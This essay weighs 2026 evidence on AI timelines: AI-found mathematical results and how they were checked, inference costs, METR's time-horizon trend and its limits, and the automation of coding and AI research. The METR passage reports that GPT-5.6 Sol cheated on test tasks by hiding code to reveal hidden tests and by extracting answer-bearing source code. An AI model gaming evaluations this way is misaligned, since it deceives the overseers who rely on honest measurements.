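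The benchmark gains give little reason to favor one side over the other. Erdil and Besiroglu already expected rapid progress in abstract reasoning because of Moravec's paradox. Benchmarks are also limited to tasks that somebody knows how to grade, and the training improves performance most on those tasks. People who expected full automation of remote work in either 2030 or 2045 could have predicted a steep rise in scores, although few people predicted one this steep in mathematics.

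### The unit distance problem

Original research is a harder test, because nobody knows the answer in advance. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

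The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then obtained a δ of about 0.014. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but the conjecture concerned what happens as *n* grows without limit. The best proven upper bound, *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

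Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Many of them lie at the same distance from the origin if the square of that distance has many prime factors of the right kind, which is why the grid contains so many equal distances. The natural way to generalise Erdős's idea is to pick one of the many richer number systems of this sort and bring in more and more primes. Sawin explained that this only gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks, so it gives no reason to think a different system would help. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, relying on known theorems to show that suitable ones exist.

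Sawin's account appears in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In it, nine mathematicians who had no part in the discovery checked the argument and gave a shorter, more general proof. OpenAI says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

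*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later attempt by other researchers using an older model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system of many agents, all running that model without internet access, arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. Its 22-page output is an unchecked draft, and the researchers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed. The result is still some evidence that OpenAI's success did not depend on one exceptional model.

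### Hundreds of results and the work of checking them

More results followed the unit distance result, which on its own might have been luck. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time.

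Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation were true, the result would be much weaker evidence that AI can do original mathematics.

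On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from an unreleased model. It had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so it posted roughly one group of results for every 11 problems. Some of the results are only partial progress. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the company did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model.

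OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By late November, others had needed corrections for flaws that invalidated their conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Sutherland expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but worried that those without a Lean proof might contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

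A Lean proof certifies only the statement written in the code. Someone must still check that the code and the paper make the same argument, and for Navier–Stokes they apparently do not. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found the mismatch, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

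Since then, claims of new results have grown faster than efforts to check them. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture (about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction) for any number of dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well-founded, but shared the 1,147 pages only with a committee of five physicists.

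In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of Claude. The Russian site 72news.ru (2026), relaying the Financial Times, adds that researchers verified the proof soon afterwards. This claim comes from the Russian newspaper Vzglyad and needs better confirmation, because 72news.ru names nobody who checked the proof. In the same article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

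### Whether this is the missing original mathematics

Erdil asked Patel for even one slightly interesting mathematical idea from a reasoning model. Erdil found it remarkable that models with so much knowledge had never found a resemblance between ideas in different fields. Patel relayed the view of people with shorter timelines that nobody had trained models to look for such connections and that doing so would not take much more computing power.

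The unit distance proof is a very good example of what Erdil said was missing. It uses algebraic number theory to settle a question in plane geometry, and the specialists who checked it found it far more than slightly interesting. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading mathematics journal without hesitation. The result came only 13 months after Erdil's remark.

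The same mathematicians also gave reasons to be less impressed. Thomas Bloom thought people had missed the counterexample because it was unlikely that anyone would spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that almost everyone believed, persist with an unpromising generalisation, and also know the right part of number theory. The model could keep trying and had the necessary knowledge. Bloom noted that the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Melanie Matchett Wood, another number theorist, believed that a group of similar experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the AI's proof, although nothing would have prompted them to try.

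Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon become obsolete, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. To explain his relief, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try number systems of increasing size. He guessed that the hints for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related problem about distances would be much longer. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

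Wiblin called the unit distance result ambiguous because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, since companies train models on it and computers can check the results. One success therefore told him little about when AI would be able to do other jobs. He was mildly surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics by then. OpenAI had also not said how much computing power it had spent on problems it failed to solve. In his account, the model had listed possible approaches and tried them until one worked. He would have been more impressed by a sudden insight that recast a whole problem, because nobody directly trains models to have those.

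He said this in July, before most of the results. The October release weakened two of his points by including hundreds of results and a count of the problems OpenAI had tried. It does not affect his main point, because more successes in a subject he expected AI to master are little evidence about messier work. No one has shown that the new proofs contain the kind of insight he was waiting for.

Besiroglu had asked for more than Erdil. He said models could solve problems isolated from their context, but were poor at inventing new ways of thinking about a subject or choosing which directions to pursue. Most of the 2026 results are not evidence against this, because they settle questions that people had already posed. The October release may be an exception. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of its questions, and suggested that the model had chosen them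 itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can do part of the work that Besiroglu thought was still beyond it.

The 2026 results therefore meet Erdil's narrow request but leave Besiroglu's broader one mostly open. Erdil treated the lack of original mathematics as evidence for his view, so these results must count against it to some extent. How much they count depends on how much likelier they were if automation is coming soon than if it is coming around 2045. The Moravec argument supports giving them little weight. Erdil's surprise that models had found no links between fields supports giving them more, but he never gave a probability that would settle how much more.

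### The cost of thinking for longer

Reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays to train a model only once. Erdil thought AI's advantage over people in speed and price had already begun to shrink and would keep shrinking, because reasoning models and agents generate a lot of text before each answer or action. If the trend continued, AI might be able to do a job but cost more than the person who does it now.

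The best-known statement of this worry is *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Inference is the computing a model does when someone uses it, and inference scaling means using more of it per answer to get better answers. In January 2026 Wiblin also suggested that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come this way, and that AI was on course to cost more than human workers.

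Redwood Research then compared the cost of AI with the cost of people on METR's software tasks. As Wiblin describes the analysis, the models' chains of reasoning had become hundreds or thousands of times longer in several years, but the cost of completing a task had stayed near 3% of what a person would charge. This was mainly because the tasks had grown too, though the price of each word a model generates had also fallen somewhat. A person who charges $100 an hour would charge $25 for a 15-minute task and $800 for an eight-hour task. At 3%, the AI would cost 75 cents for the first and $24 for the second, which is 32 times as much but no less competitive.

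Ord and Redwood Research can both be right, because Ord measured how much of the improvement came from spending more on each answer, while Redwood Research measured whether that spending had caught up with human wages. The prediction that AI will become more expensive than human workers depends on Redwood Research's measurement, and that prediction has so far failed on METR's tasks. Wiblin dropped most of his earlier concern about cost and no longer expects it to constrain AI much in the next few years.

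One benchmark can't settle the question for other kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming, where the Moravec argument predicts that AI will have a large advantage. Erdil's forecast of rising costs was about messier tasks. The 3% also covers only tasks that AI completed. The human cost is based on people who are new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. In those cases the AI's cost would be about 30% of the person's.

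The cost of AI relative to a person's would have to double five times from 3% before the two were equal. Wiblin thinks companies could use this gap on important problems by letting a model think about 30 times as long for roughly the price of a human worker. He expects only a limited, one-time gain from that.

OpenAI's mathematical results suggest that the computing needed to solve a problem can vary widely. The company estimated that the computing for all ten of its August solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not report what it had spent on problems it failed to solve. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Toyo Keizai's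 *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, Navier–Stokes took about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, which is about 880,000 hours of agent time.

A steep rise in cost on the hardest problem fits Erdil's expectation, but nobody knows what people would have charged to solve it, since it had gone unsolved for about 90 years. Cheap answers also don't refute his hardware argument, because AI could be far cheaper than a person on each task while there were still too few chips to do everyone's work.

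## Weigh the growing length of tasks that AI agents complete

Scores on math problems give little information about tasks that take hours or weeks, which make up much of a remote worker's job. Many forecasters track AI's progress on longer tasks with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

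### How METR gets a time horizon

METR uses a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. A program can check whether each attempt succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate.

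Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the model's chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR chooses *h* and *β* for each model so that the curve fits the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. The formula gives a 50% chance of success on a task of length *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

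For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. On this shallow curve, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

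### From one hour to more than sixteen

The table gives the best-known points in the series. The first four are METR's estimates of January 2026.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
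| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 about a year apart. A twelvefold rise in task length over that year is about 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every three and a half months.

The doubling time depends on the starting year. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and re-estimated the trend. The new suite has no results for models from before 2023, so METR used its old estimates for those.

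| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows between three and four times in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeen times. Changing the task suite also changed the trend, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

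In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested whether the fast growth in time horizons comes from METR's method. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would have been faster than METR's chart shows.

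*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend measured from 2024 starts with models such as GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes, so some of the trend's speed comes from this easier range. That can't explain the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour.

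Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast of growth in task length was nearly right. They expected the length of tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time to double every 4.5 months, which implied about 80 minutes by February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have implied 45. Forecasters who expect full automation soon were therefore right about this, although METR changed its set of test tasks in between. The result is only weak evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu, because they had also expected quick progress on coding.

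### Why the suite cannot measure the best models

As models' time horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the suite, small choices in the analysis change the estimates more. On 20 March 2026, METR (2026) described an error that it had corrected on 3 March. Its fitting procedure had penalized high values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The penalty had also made the 80% horizons too low for all models.

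The same post tested other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from high scores on a handful of public RE-Bench tasks, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed cut the horizon to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

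It is also uncertain how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks take eight hours or more. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so the longest estimates are probably too high. A rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

A 40% error is about three quarters of a doubling, or only three months of progress if task length doubles every four months. The full confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at that pace.

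The more serious problem is that no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, few tasks remain that could show the length at which its success rate falls below 50%. METR has marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable since it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, so the figure for that model is a lower bound. The 30-hour limit also restricts the test that Greenblatt derived from Anthropic's forecast. His condition for March 2026 was that AI should usually complete day-long tasks, and Opus 4.6 met it with about a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task. His condition for June concerns two-week tasks, which the suite cannot test.

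Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts, so it isn't a good measure of the model's progress along the trend.

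METR has since turned to other tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model under a tight budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evidence on public models. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept growing exponentially.

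Models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, which fit Erdil's view that research involves much that a coding test leaves out. But this is only one measurement, and forecasters would need several more to see how fast AI is improving at such work. They would also need to know how often METR's staff find a person's design useful.

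### Forecasts that rest on the trend

The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend as the main input to its forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes helped move Kokotajlo's median forecast to mid-2028.

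A working year is about 2,000 hours, and reaching that from 70 minutes takes almost 11 doublings. At a steady four months each, they would end in September 2029. To finish by mid-2028 they would have to average about 2.6 months, so the forecast also depends on doublings getting shorter, as Lifland and Jurkovic had thought they might in 2025. Kokotajlo made a judgement to lower the requirement from three years to one, which removed about one and a half doublings, or six months. Kokotajlo has since become more alarmed, writing that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

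In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil and now works at METR, made a more cautious forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being under about 40. METR then measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead.

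Even at the slow rate, 12 hours in February would become about 32 by December, so she had good reason to abandon her forecast of 24 hours. Reaching 100 hours would take about three doublings in ten months, slightly faster than the trend of one doubling every four months. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she noted that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least sometimes on 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Nobody can properly check either forecast with the suite she had in mind, because its scale stops at 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's own capability index that the best models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

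### Extending the trend to a month of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, counting the doublings left gives an estimate of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which leaves 7.2 doublings. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which leaves 5.4.

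| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 70 minutes, February 2026 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Mythos Preview, 4 hours, March 2026 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |

All four dates fall at least 14 years before Erdil's, but they are for well-specified software tasks. Extending them to all remote work requires several more assumptions.

The people METR timed were new to each project. By Wiblin's figure, an experienced employee would need a tenth of the time, so a task that counts as a month of work would take them about two days.

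The length of tasks that AI agents can complete also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends elsewhere, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found roughly exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Remote work would not be fully automated until the slowest of these fields was.

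Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and always fails at the rest. An employer can rerun the AI on the tasks it sometimes completes, but people still have to do the ones it never completes.

The next table expresses these three problems as waiting times. It assumes a tenfold gap for background knowledge and a hundredfold gap between software and the slowest field. Raising success from 80% to 99% requires a horizon about 210 times as long if *β* stays at 0.6.

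| What AI must make up | Extra doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, for background knowledge | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Hundredfold, for the slowest field | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |
| From 80% to 99% success | 7.7 | 31 months | 54 months |
| All three | 17.7 | About 6 years | About 10 years |

Adding these allowances to the dates for Opus 4.6 gives 2034 at the fast rate and 2040 at the slow one. The slow date is close to Besiroglu's forecast. The same chart can therefore support a short timeline or a fairly long one, depending on the doubling time and on gaps that nobody has measured well.

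The allowances are rough, and some could be too large because they may overlap and many remote jobs contain few tasks that take a month. The curve is also a poor guide to 99% reliability, because models sometimes fail very easy tasks on which it predicts almost certain success. Cotra suggests the wait could also be shorter because most projects that take many months consist of smaller pieces. An AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage a project of almost any size by dividing it up. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't know the whole could itself take two months.

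Other assumptions point to a longer wait. The slow date needs steady growth for 14 years, and Erdil and Barnett doubt that computing power can keep growing at its present rate for much more than ten. More importantly, the calculation treats all work as if it were on METR's scale, only further along. Erdil argues that research is full of messy detail, but METR's suite contains only clear tasks with checkable results. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. If what AI learns from checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other work, more doublings on METR's chart won't be enough to automate that work.

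### Comparing the trend with other work

METR's trend can be tested outside software by having workers judge AI on a wide range of tasks. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran such a study with over 3,000 text tasks and 17,000 ratings from workers. It found broad, gradual gains and little sign that AI suddenly becomes able to do one kind of task after another. The group's announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), contrasts this with METR's evidence that AI can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years.

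METR's formula explains that contrast. With *β* at 0.6, raising the chance of success on a task of fixed length from 10% to 90% takes a 1,500-fold increase in *h*, or between ten and eleven doublings. That takes about three and a half years if *h* doubles every four months, and about six years if it doubles every seven. Whether this counts as a surge depends partly on the doubling time, and a change spread over six years would look gradual to most workers.

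Workers saw AI improve across a wide range of text tasks, which is evidence against the idea that it is improving only at coding and mathematics. These gains do not show that AI is close to doing any of the workers' jobs, because each text task is a defined piece of work. A gradual rise in the success rate also implies a long period in which AI does most tasks adequately but still needs people to catch its failures.

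AI companies' records of their own work allow a more direct comparison. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate, so it alone would delay a forecast by less than two years. Naam's stronger objection is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

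OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's recent trend.

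The same fit puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points per month are too few to test the fit, and the 80% figures extrapolate it to tasks much shorter than the ones OpenAI measured. The October value nevertheless matches the one Naam reached from fuller data. If the fit is right, OpenAI's agents got much better at attempting long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Erdil's milestone requires AI to do every task a remote worker does, so progress on dependability matters more for his date than growth in 50% horizons.

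## Weigh the automation of coding and AI research

Short-timeline forecasters expect AI to automate coding, then AI research, and soon afterwards everything else. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, published in May 2025, Mechanize's founders explained why they expected a long wait between the first step and the last (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They observed that AI models already did better than most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to supervise coding agents (models that write, run and correct code on their own) very closely. They thought that agents were unreliable, coped badly with large amounts of material at once, and could act independently only in narrow settings.

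The founders blamed the training data. Models learn much less efficiently than brains do, so they need an enormous amount of practice, and text from the internet gives them little practice at doing a job. The training environments of 2025 were crude, and the founders compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access or important features of the standard tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once.

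Grading was another obstacle. A program can easily check whether a code change passes existing tests, but it is much harder to write one that judges whether an agent has understood a customer who has no full specification in mind, kept the code easy to maintain, or avoided early decisions that are hard to undo. Mechanize had a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

The founders also predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of lines of code, but that most engineers would keep their jobs and spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write nearly all machine code, and they did not eliminate software engineering. By full automation of software engineering, the founders meant that technology companies would no longer need anyone with software expertise. They thought this would take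 an AI able to do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, so it would probably come after AI had taken over a large share of other office work.

A rising share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence against a date around 2045, because the founders had predicted it. Evidence about the remaining work, especially AI research, is much more useful for deciding between the two sides.

### What the laboratories measured

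According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This count is conservative because Anthropic's attribution system misses some lines that Claude wrote, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. The reported share does not clearly reach the 90% that Amodei had expected by September 2025.

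The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

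Self-reported gains from AI vary a good deal. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the share of research that AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026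 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them, so nobody outside the company can easily check the result. The scale may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it to AL4 by August.

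In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once.

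### The founders' list a year later

Agents have improved a great deal at most of what the founders complained about. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions and counted one as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent.

Agents can also act in much broader settings. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude took about two hours to trace the problem to one obscure debugging flag, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, mostly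 because understanding other people's bugs is slow.

By 2026, Erdil had narrowed his account of what agents still lacked. In the podcast episode *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, with Niederman and Yang, he said that a year earlier developers could challenge a model with a list of specific requirements from a public code repository, but that models had become too good for this. He now thought the hard part was anticipating how people would use the software. For example, a model may write a password box that freezes the page when somebody accidentally pastes in a whole document. He said models had similar trouble designing an API, the set of commands through which other programs use a service, because they could not predict what its users would need.

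Mechanize tested this by giving models 24 hours to build an emulator of Nintendo's Game Boy Advance console from scratch. On this console, the same game and the same button presses always produce the same images, and the models could compare their work with a perfect emulator at any time. Most only let a game start up and checked the first images. The more careful ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pressed a few buttons to get past the opening menu, but none played the games. Their emulators usually started games well and performed badly once play began.

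Both laboratories have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date. It is still useful because the whole task could be checked, and the agents failed largely because they did not check enough.

### Huge projects that are cheap to check

Greenblatt was more optimistic about the same kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) gives his estimates for projects whose results are easy and cheap to check and which need few new ideas. He thought public models as of 1 March 2026 had even odds of completing such projects when they would take a person between a month and several years. That is about 20 times the time horizon on METR's task suite. He had expected about four times, and the surprise was one reason he nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the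 end of 2028.

Greenblatt attributes this to AI's ability to write its own tests for such a project and work against them until the budget runs out. It makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it tries again. Easy checking also helps during training. He thinks these two effects explain why AI is so much better at these tasks than at ones where only the developer can check the result.

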